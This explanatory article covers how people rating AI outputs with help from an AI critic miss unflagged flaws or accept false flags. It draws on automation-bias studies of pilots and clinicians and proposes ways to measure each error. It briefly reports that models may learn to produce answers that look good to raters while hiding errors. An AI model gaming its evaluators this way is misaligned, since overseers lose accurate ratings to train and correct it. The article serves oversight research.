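# Missed flaws and false flaws: two errors people make when an AI critic helps them evaluate AI outputs

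## What is critique-assisted evaluation, and which two errors can it cause?

In critique-assisted evaluation, a person rates an AI model's answer to a question with the help of a second model. The second model, called the critic, reads the question and answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws. The person, called the reviewer, reads the question, the answer and these comments before settling on a rating. A comment that reports a particular flaw is called a flag. The reviewer can make two kinds of error involving the critic. An omission error is missing a real flaw that the critic did not flag, and a commission error is accepting a flag for a flaw that does not exist. Both terms come from research on automated aids in aircraft cockpits.

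### Why people rate AI outputs, and why it gets harder

Nobody can write down a formula for scoring an essay or a piece of advice, so developers train models on people's judgments instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short segments of an AI agent's behaviour and trained the agent on their preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers adopted, works similarly. People rate a sample of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters see only a small share of the model's outputs, but their judgments set the training target for all of them.

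Developers also need ratings for evaluation and monitoring, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside training. For example, if a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gets its facts wrong, someone has to mark the answers.

Human evaluation depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is difficult for some outputs. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the examples of machine code, corporate networks, and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects appear long after the rating. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, observe that coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Better models don't solve the problem, because training removes only the errors that reviewers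 notice. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how models may learn to write answers that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically miss.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. People first train an assistant on a task simple enough for them to judge alone. That assistant then helps them evaluate a more capable system, and the process repeats. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes grow or shrink as they carry over into the next one's training. A critic is one of the simplest assistants that could fill this role, and OpenAI researchers have since built critics for summaries and code.

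### The premise: checking a flaw is easier than finding one

A small example shows why a critic might help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use a task in which a user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Here is a simplified answer:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
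    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The function works out the full path and tests whether it begins with "/safedir". Its one real bug is that it also opens files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_backup", because their paths begin with the same characters.

A reviewer who reads the flag "this also admits /safedir_backup" can confirm it in seconds by comparing two strings. Without the flag, the reviewer has to think of such a directory name while reading code that looks sensible. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state the general premise in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs.

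They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are. For many problems a solution is quick to check and, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. A standard case is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Critique adds another layer. Write V(x, y) for "a person recognises y as a valid critique of answer x". Then the search for a flawless answer becomes

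∃x ∀y ¬V(x, y)

or in words: there is an answer x such that no critique y of it holds up. The reviewer never has to search through the critiques. The critic searches, and the reviewer only decides whether V is true of the critique on the screen.

The formula also shows that one valid critique is enough to refute the claim that an answer is flawless, while establishing the claim requires every possible critique to fail. The reviewer can therefore check a flaw that the critic flags, but has no critique to check when the critic flags nothing, so the premise doesn't help in that case even if it is true.

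Checking a critique is not always easier than judging the answer itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a question about how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may require judging a claim about economics, which may in turn require forecasting the climate's effects, so the reviewer ends up with a question about as hard as the original. They also concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. If so, the reviewer cannot rely on easy checking to identify false flags.

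### The possible cases

The function also returns the file without closing it. A critic might flag this as a resource leak, and the flag would be persuasive because it describes the code correctly. Unlike the prefix test, though, the open file is not a real flaw, so this would be a false flag. The user asked for a file object, and whoever receives it needs it open.

| Point in the code | Critic | Reviewer | Outcome | Effect on the rating |
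|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix test (real flaw) | Flags it | Accepts the flag | Flaw caught with help | Right |
| Prefix test (real flaw) | Flags it | Rejects the flag | Rejected true flag | Too high |
| Prefix test (real flaw) | Silent | Finds it alone | Flaw caught without help | Right |
| Prefix test (real flaw) | Silent | Passes it | **Omission error** | Too high |
| Open file (no flaw) | Flags it | Accepts the flag | **Commission error** | Too low |
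| Open file (no flaw) | Flags it | Rejects the flag | False flag dismissed | Right |
| Open file (no flaw) | Silent | Passes it | Nothing to catch | Right |
| Open file (no flaw) | Silent | Objects anyway | Reviewer's own false alarm | Too low |

Saunders and colleagues gave their models several tasks, including two that closely match the reviewer's job. In one, the model reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer contains any flaws. In the other, it also reads a critique and decides whether the critique is valid and helpful. A reviewer makes an omission error by wrongly deciding that the answer has no flaws, and a commission error by wrongly accepting the critique as valid and helpful. The two decisions require different skills, so a reviewer can be good at one and poor at the other.

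The rejected true flag belongs in the table because it does the same damage to the rating as an omission error, even though the critic was right. Automation researchers would call it under-reliance, or disuse, which means failing to follow an aid that is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes that research and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. A trusting reviewer accepts a false flag, which is a commission error, and a reviewer who has recognized too many false flags may dismiss the next flag even if it is true.

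Some flags are true but trivial, such as a complaint about a variable name. A reviewer who accepts one of these nitpicks has not made a commission error, because the flag is not false, but giving it too much weight will still lower the rating.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how often a critic creates the conditions for each error:

recall = real flaws that the critic flags ÷ all real flaws

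precision = true flags ÷ all flags

Suppose the critic flags both the prefix test and the open file. It has flagged the one real flaw, so its recall on this function is 1. Only one of its two flags is correct, so its precision is ½. If it flags only the open file, both numbers are 0. If it flags nothing, recall is 0 and precision is undefined, since there are no flags to divide by.

Recall and precision are very coarse for a single function, so imagine a batch of 100 functions with one real bug each (the figures from here on are invented). The critic writes 90 flags, of which 60 name the real bug in 60 different functions and 30 are false. Its recall is 60% and its precision is about 67%. Each of the 40 unflagged bugs could lead to an omission error, and each of the 30 false flags could lead to a commission error. How many do depends on the reviewers. Recall and precision describe only the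 critic, and poor precision doesn't harm a reviewer's ratings if the reviewer checks every flag and gets every check right.

### Flaws the reviewer would have missed anyway

Say that reviewers who read the critiques pass 28 of the 40 unflagged bugs. Their omission rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. It would be unfair to blame the critic for all of it, because some of these bugs are simply hard to see. What the critic's presence added is the excess omission:

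excess omission = miss rate with the silent critic − miss rate with no critic

with both rates taken over the same reviewers and the same bugs. If these reviewers, working alone, would have passed 20 of the 40, their baseline is 50% and the excess is 20 percentage points, or 8 bugs. Those are the bugs that got through because people searched less, or searched elsewhere, once they had a critique in hand. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), on AI critiques of scientific papers, raises the second possibility: a detailed critique can cover a lot of ground and still influence which issues the human supervisor attends to.

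The comparison needs to use the same bugs because a critic tends not to flag subtle flaws, and people miss subtle flaws too. Suppose the reviewers alone would have missed 30 of all 100 bugs. Comparing the 70% with that 30% would suggest an excess of 40 points, but half of it would come from the difficulty of the bugs. Someone who has already read a function can't review it again as a first-time reader, so in practice an experimenter compares similar groups of people. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on cockpit aids, describes a design of this kind, in which one group had an automated monitor that did not flag certain events and another group faced the same events with no monitor.

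If the reviewers also reject 3 of the 60 true flags, they let through 28 + 3 = 31 bugs with the critic, compared with 30 without it. The critic would then have found most of the bugs and changed which ones got through, but barely changed the total. With a smaller excess, reviewers would let through far fewer bugs with the critic than without it. The excess could even be negative if reviewers use the time the flags save them to search for bugs themselves.

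Skitka points out that commission errors have no such baseline, because a person can only follow a wrong directive if an aid issues one. This is true by definition, but some reviewers believe that a function should always close its files and would have marked this one down without a critic. When such a reviewer accepts the false flag, the error counts as a commission error even though the idea did not come from the critic. The last row of the table shows how often this happens.

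### Silence and "no problems found"

A critic can fail to flag the prefix test by commenting only on other parts of the function, by returning nothing, or by writing "no problems found". In each case, a reviewer who misses the bug makes an omission error as defined here, because the critic did not flag it, but the three cases give the reviewer different information. Comments on other lines imply very little about the prefix test, although a reader may take them for a complete list of flaws. "No problems found" is a false claim about the whole answer. A reviewer who relies on it is following wrong advice, as in a commission error, but the effect on the rating is that of an omission error. An experiment that mixes explicit all-clears with the other two cases cannot show whether people stopped looking because they saw no warning or because they read a reassurance.

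Some critics always write a critique. Saunders and colleagues made their model write one even when the answer was perfect, and treated whether there was anything to criticise as a separate task with its own score. A critic built like this never gives an all-clear unless its designers add one, perhaps by showing critiques only when that score is high. Its comment on a flawless answer can only be a false flag or a nitpick. Designers therefore determine which rows of the table can occur when they choose what the critic does if it finds nothing.

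### What the errors do to training and testing

An omission error leads the evaluator to rate a bad answer too highly. In testing, this makes the model look safer or more accurate than it is. In training, it rewards the model for writing the prefix test, which makes the model more likely to write it again.

A commission error gives a good answer too low a rating, and training a model on such ratings can be just as harmful. For example, reviewers might mark down a corrected function with a proper directory check because it leaves the file open. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to close the file before returning it, so the caller couldn't read it.

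The two errors do not reliably cancel. When a reviewer compares two answers, an omission error on the worse one and a commission error on the better one both favor the worse answer. On a single answer, the errors can hide each other. A reviewer who misses the flawed prefix test but accepts the false complaint about the open file will give the original function the low rating it deserves, but for the wrong reason. Anyone who checks only the rating will count this as a success.

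Occasional carelessness does limited harm because random errors tend to average out over many ratings. When reviewers share a critic, their errors become less random. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could degrade training. For example, if a critic always overlooks prefix tests, a majority vote among five reviewers offers little protection because all five have read the same critique.

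## What did aviation and medicine learn about the two errors?

Psychologists began to measure omission and commission errors in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airliner cockpits. The computers flew the plane, calculated routes and diagnosed faults, and they were usually right. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago suspected that people would stop checking the computers and so make errors they would not have made alone. Medical researchers later adopted the two terms to study software that advises doctors.

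### Automation bias

A pilot who sees an engine fire warning can check the other instruments before acting or act on the warning alone. The second option is faster and, with a good warning system, nearly always correct. In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the title term to mean letting an automated cue replace a careful search for information. This habit can produce both errors, because pilots who rely on the system may miss problems it doesn't announce and follow its instructions when they are wrong.

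The trade publication Aviation Today lists several reasons that Skitka and her colleagues gave for this habit. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They also slack off when they share a task with others, and the computer may count as one of the others. They tend to obey authorities too, and a computer can seem like an authority to someone who believes it is smarter than they are. The first two reasons could explain both errors, but obedience mainly explains commission errors, because when the computer is silent, there is no instruction to obey.

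Some researchers use "automation bias" more narrowly. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) connects automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. A paper that reports on "automation bias" may therefore cover only commission errors.

### Students with an imperfect aid

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known comparison of people with and without an aid, which Skitka describes in detail in her report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone.

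Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events. On six others it gave no message although a response was due, and on the remaining six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who doubted the aid could check it against another part of the screen.

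The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The excess omission was therefore about 38 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the aided group's misses. (A later passage in the NASA report puts this group's accuracy on the six events at 65%, but the mean implies 59%, and Aviation Today also reports a 41% miss rate.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

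The aid improved the students' total score all the same. Skitka gives the totals and the scores on the 88 ordinary events, and the rest of this table follows by arithmetic:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
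| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Together, the two errors cancelled more than half of the aid's benefit. Each correct announcement added about 0.13 of a correct response, each silent failure removed about 0.38, and each wrong directive removed about 0.65. At those rates, three correct announcements offset one silent failure, and five offset one wrong directive. This is only a rough guide to when an imperfect aid is worth having, because people adjust to the aid they have and the rates would probably change with a better or worse one.

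The omission figures are also a little low because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

The students underestimated how reliable the aid was, so an exaggerated idea of its reliability doesn't seem to explain their errors. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but the average student guessed about 81% and 82%. Students who believed more strongly that following the aid made their own responses more accurate tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map also made more of both, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves rather than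 reporting its cause.

### Did they look at the gauges?

A student who follows a wrong directive may not have checked the gauge, or may have checked it and trusted the aid more. Skitka calls the first explanation short-circuited analysis and the second discounting. The difference matters when designing any aid, because showing people the contrary evidence should help if they missed it but won't help much if they saw it and dismissed it.

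She tested this with written scenarios that gave participants information from both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane and hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was near or far away. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

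The average was 0.01, so the students showed no overall preference for the computer. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, whether or not a mistake would be very dangerous. Some individuals leaned one way or the other, and the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 rather than zero. In a second scenario, 69 other students considered a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about its oil pressure, and the average was −0.01.

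Skitka's conclusion that people make commission errors because they fail to check fits the results well. But the students had no joystick to attend to, and they knew the exact reliability of each source, which pilots seldom know. Mosier and colleagues also found some evidence of a different problem in real pilots, who were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If an instruction can change what people believe they saw, putting the evidence on the screen may not always be enough.

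### Professional pilots and two-person crews

Trained pilots made the same errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

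Some of them might have shut the engine down without an automated message. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, but so did 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. Because the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, it may just mean that careful pilots also feel accountable.

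Another obvious remedy is to add a second person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 solo crews. They used the same simulator and an aid with the same six silent failures and six wrong directives. In the two-person crews, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. In the NASA report, Skitka gives averages of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six, or 31% and 54%. Two-person crews did no better than single students on either type of error.

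The experimenters also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the other instruments, and a second learned that they must. A third learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them, and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
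|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about both errors | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Neither the instruction that they must check nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. None of these measures significantly changed omission errors, even though the teaching covered them and included advice to watch the instruments when the aid gave no message.

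A directive may be easier to guard against because it gives people something definite to check. To guard against silent failures, people have to go back to monitoring everything themselves for the whole flight, including the long stretches when nothing is wrong. The failure of the "Verify" label doesn't fit this explanation as well, since the label put a reminder exactly where people needed one. They may have stopped reading it after a while. With only 32 crews for each type of training, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect on omission errors.

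### Doctors with software that advises them

A clinician using decision software is often closer to a reviewer than a pilot is, because the clinician studies one case and makes a judgment about it. Medical researchers also found a baseline for commission errors by having the clinician judge each case alone, and again after seeing the software's advice. They call it a negative consultation when wrong advice changes a correct judgment to an incorrect one.

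In their 2012 review of the medical literature, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias this way. The review found rates of 6% to 11% across several specialties, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a meta-analysis in which faulty software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. Both figures come from a small body of work, and most studies of such software measure overall performance.

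One study tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but the experts also made negative consultations, in which they abandoned a correct judgment after seeing wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7%.

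Half the images in each round had a time limit. Negative consultations were no more frequent under the limit, but the experts' answers in them fell further from the true percentage. Experts depended less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

Estimating a percentage also shows something that a yes-or-no decision hides, which is that people can accept part of a piece of advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

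weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the expert has moved halfway and given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence increased under time pressure. A reviewer scoring an answer out of ten could also move partway toward an AI critic's judgment, taking off one point for a false flaw that would justify taking off three if it were real.

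The 7% here and the 65% in the flight simulator measure different things, so they do not show that pathologists are more careful than students. The students' rate covers only events with a wrong directive. A negative consultation also requires that the person was right at first, which leaves out everyone who would have been wrong anyway. The pathology software also gave an estimate for every image, so it could not cause omission errors by giving none.

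*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a medical experiment on both errors, using a simulated drug-prescribing system that warns about dangerous prescriptions. A missing warning can lead to an omission error, and a false warning can lead to a commission error. Lyell and colleagues observed both, and stressed that clinicians need to verify the warnings. However, people have less reason to verify warnings as they become more accurate.

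Wrong suggestions can also strongly affect experienced radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

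Omission and commission errors describe what goes wrong on a single case, but people also learn from an aid's past failures and change how they use it. Joachim Meyer divided responses to warnings into compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to do nothing as long as no alarm sounds. (The "reliance" in "over-reliance" covers both.) A commission error is compliance with a false alarm, and an omission error is reliance on an alarm that should have sounded but didn't.

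In theory the two should depend on different facts about the aid. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right, which is the aid's precision. Someone who hears nothing needs to know how often silence is right. Researchers call this the negative predictive value:

negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ all silences

Suppose that an aid makes 1,000 checks and that 50 of them involve a real problem (the figures are invented). Its designers can set it to sound only when the evidence is strong, or to sound at the slightest sign of trouble:

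| Setting | Problems caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 30 of 50 | 10 | 30 of 40, or 75% | 940 of 960, or 97.9% |
| Slightest sign | 48 of 50 | 72 | 48 of 120, or 40% | 878 of 880, or 99.8% |

With the sensitive setting, a reasonable user would trust the aid's silence more and its alarms less. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce users' compliance with alarms, and misses should mainly reduce their reliance on silence. Users who comply less act on fewer false alarms but also ignore more true ones, while users who rely less find more of the problems the aid missed but spend more time looking.

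Experiments have broadly supported this, but the two responses have not proved completely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. So an aid that often gave false alarms also made people less willing to trust its silence, even though its silence could still be good evidence that nothing was wrong.

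One possible explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice. An alarm draws the user's attention and a quick check shows that nothing is wrong, whereas the user learns of a miss only by happening to find the problem. False alarms might therefore lower people's general opinion of an aid more than misses do, and so affect every use they make of it.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a simulated task in which 68 participants monitored drones for collisions. Some aids tended to miss collisions and others tended to give false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of aid, but participants still complied more with aids that tended to miss collisions and relied more on aids that tended to give false alarms.

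The result shows that people can lose the same amount of trust in two aids but use them differently, in the direction that Meyer's theory predicts. It doesn't prove that the two responses are independent. False alarms could reduce reliance somewhat, as Dixon and colleagues found, and still reduce it less than misses do. Even if the two responses are only partly separate, a single rating of how much someone trusts an aid cannot predict both errors. Researchers also need to separate a person's ability to spot problems from their general readiness to report them, and they use signal detection measures to do this.

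### What carries over to critiques

The flight experiments give good reason to expect reviewers to make both errors. Participants made both even when they had been warned that the aid was imperfect, when they were trained professionals, and when checking took only a glance. The errors may be more or less common among reviewers, though, because judging an AI output differs from watching gauges.

Most critiques include an explanation. Skitka's aid indicated which button students should press, whereas a critic may identify a line of code and describe what is wrong with it. This directs reviewers to the right place and makes them more likely to check it, which should help if people make commission errors by failing to check. But participants in the scenario studies were given the evidence for both sides, while a critique usually contains only the case against the answer, so the reviewer has to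 supply the defence. The false flag about the open file in section 1 gives a true reason and an exact location, and a reviewer who checks only those will accept it.

A reviewer of AI outputs often has no reliable source to check the critic against. Skitka could call it an error to follow the aid because the students knew that the other instruments were always right. Code comes closest, since a reviewer can run the function on a path such as "/safedir_backup" and see what happens. There is no such quick test for an essay or a summary of a long book. A reviewer who accepts a false flag after honestly trying to check it has not been lazy, and a lesson on automation bias would not help them much.

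A critic's silence also differs from silence in the simulator. There, each event called for one response, and an unannounced gauge event disappeared after ten seconds. A flawed answer stays on the screen, so the reviewer can reread it as often as they like and misses a flaw by deciding to stop. The answer may also contain several flaws, only some of which the critic flags. A reader may take the critic's comments for a complete list, as noted in Section 1, and finding that the comments are correct could strengthen the impression that nothing is missing.

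The students' baseline was also unusually good. They missed only 3% of the events without an aid, because a gauge in its red zone is easy to recognise once you look at it, so the excess could have been as high as 97 points. If reviewers working alone already miss half of the bugs in a set of functions, the excess cannot be more than 50 points, however little they search when they have a critic. A smaller excess on difficult material would therefore not necessarily mean that the reviewers were more vigilant.

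Finally, reviewers have less opportunity to learn from a critic's misses than from its false alarms. Jackson and colleagues had to deliberately make misses as noticeable as false alarms, which doesn't happen in ordinary reviewing. A reviewer who checks a false flag may discover that it is false, and the theory predicts that they will comply less next time. But if they pass a flaw the critic didn't flag, they usually never find out, so they have no reason to rely on the critic less.

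## How can the two errors be measured separately?

To measure omission errors, an experimenter needs real flaws that the critic doesn't flag. To measure commission errors, the experimenter needs false flags. Both require knowing the truth about every item, so experimenters usually put seeded flaws into some answers and have experts confirm that others are sound. A comparison group judges the same items with no critic. This design yields three numbers:

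m = unflagged flaws that reviewers miss ÷ all unflagged flaws

m₀ = the same share, for the same flaws, when reviewers have no critic

a = false flags that reviewers endorse ÷ all false flags

The excess omission from Section 1 is m − m₀.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues comes close to this design. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one dangerous medicine. For three patients, the software correctly warned about it. For three others, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, students had no warning software. Each student judged each patient only once, but the experimenters randomly assigned patients to conditions for each student, so all three conditions used the same set of patients.

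| Error | Software warns about the medicine | Software is silent about it | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous medicine | 8.3% | 77.8% (m) | 49.1% (m₀) |
| Refusing the safe medicine | 64.3% (a) | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The excess omission was 28.7 percentage points. The bottom row also gives a baseline for commission errors. Students with no software refused the safe medicine 7.4% of the time, so the false warnings account for about 57 of the 64 points.

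A high baseline limits the excess (Section 2), so raw differences are hard to compare across experiments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a measure that divides the actual change by the largest change possible. The prescribing software raised the share of dangerous medicines that students missed by 28.7 points out of a possible 50.9, so they missed 56% of those they would have caught alone. The same calculation for the students in Skitka's flight simulator gives 39%, although their excess was larger in points.

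The prescribing experiment doesn't isolate omission, because the missing warning and the false warning always came together. A student who believed the false warning may have stopped looking because the problem seemed solved. A cleaner experiment would include some items where the critic only misses a flaw and others where it only reports a false one.

### What overall scores hide

Many studies report only whether people judged more accurately with help, which can hide the correct judgments that the help spoiled. In Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, 26 family doctors each prescribed for 20 invented cases, then saw advice that was correct 70% of the time and were allowed to change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% because they changed 13.1% of their decisions from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong.

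Even the 5.2% understates the harm, because it is a share of all 520 decisions, most of which came with good advice. If all 27 decisions behind that figure followed wrong advice, the doctors spoiled 17% of the 156 decisions where that could happen.

Counting the flaws that reviewers find is no better. A reviewer can find every flaw the critic found by endorsing every flag without thought, and the count doesn't include the false flags endorsed along with them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had a similar problem when he tested AI systems that review scientific papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and made 512 comments in all, and the same model with its extended reasoning turned off caught 66 and made 704 comments. Litvak could not tell how many of the other comments were correct, so he could measure recall but not precision.

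The count can hide omission errors too, as in the invented example in Section 1, where eight extra misses barely changed the total.

### A signal detection example

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. For a reviewer, a hit is marking a flawed answer as flawed, and a false alarm is marking a sound answer as flawed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

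d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells flawed answers from sound ones, with higher values meaning better discrimination. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before finding fault. A negative c means the reviewer finds fault readily.

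Suppose that reviewers produce these results (the rates are invented):

| | No critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.842 | −0.385 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.33 |

The reviewers catch many more flaws with the critic, but d′ barely changes. This means they have become more willing to call an answer flawed, but hardly better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Without the critic, the same reviewers could have reached a hit rate of 85% by being stricter, and the theory predicts that they would then have rejected about 37% of the sound answers. With the critic they reject 35%, so at that hit rate the critic reduces false rejections by about two percentage points.

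Overall accuracy would be useless here, because the experimenter could make the same critic look helpful or harmful by changing the share of flawed answers. If half the answers are flawed, accuracy is 75% with or without the critic. If four in five are flawed, the critic raises it from 72% to 81%, and if only one in five is flawed, the critic lowers it from 78% to 69%.

A real improvement shows up as a higher d′. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which analysts learned to recognise AI-generated images. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved by only 0.12, a change small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the analysts didn't just learn to answer "AI" more often, even though the training used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones.

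m and a can't be calculated from d′ and c alone, because d′ and c pool answers the critic flagged with answers it didn't. Take the hit rate of 85% and suppose that reviewers accept 95% of true flags. If the critic flags 60% of the flawed answers, reviewers must be missing 30% of the rest. If it flags 80%, they must be missing 55% of the rest. Both omission rates produce the same d′ and c, so an experimenter has to score the flagged and unflagged answers separately.

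A hit can also be an accident, since a reviewer may mark down a flawed answer for something that isn't wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that check other models' recommendations, tested whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated, and 98% of the hits did. Saunders and colleagues made a similar check for the intended flaw in their work on critiques. Asking reviewers about each flag as well as recording their ratings, as *EduPanel* (2026) did for planted AI scores, is useful because someone can recognise a false flag or accept it as true without changing the rating.

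### Negative consultation and the West Point study

Many experiments measure negative consultations, which are correct first judgments that people abandon after wrong advice. This simpler design needs no comparison group, because each person's first judgment is the baseline.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used it with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

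On the easier images, where participants could see everything they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all advised trials, whether the advice was good or bad, and the public did so in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, which are closer to *a* as defined above. These rates are still somewhat low, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer the AI recommended and so had no switch to make.

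The public's rate is also hard to interpret. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Many of the public's correct first answers were therefore probably lucky guesses. The experiment counts someone who drops a guess after getting advice the same way as someone who abandons a considered judgment.

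Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that omission errors "could not be assessed" with their design. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. In trials without a recommendation, they learned that their team couldn't be reached, made a single identification and moved on. These trials show how well people do alone, but not what they do when they expect a warning and none comes.

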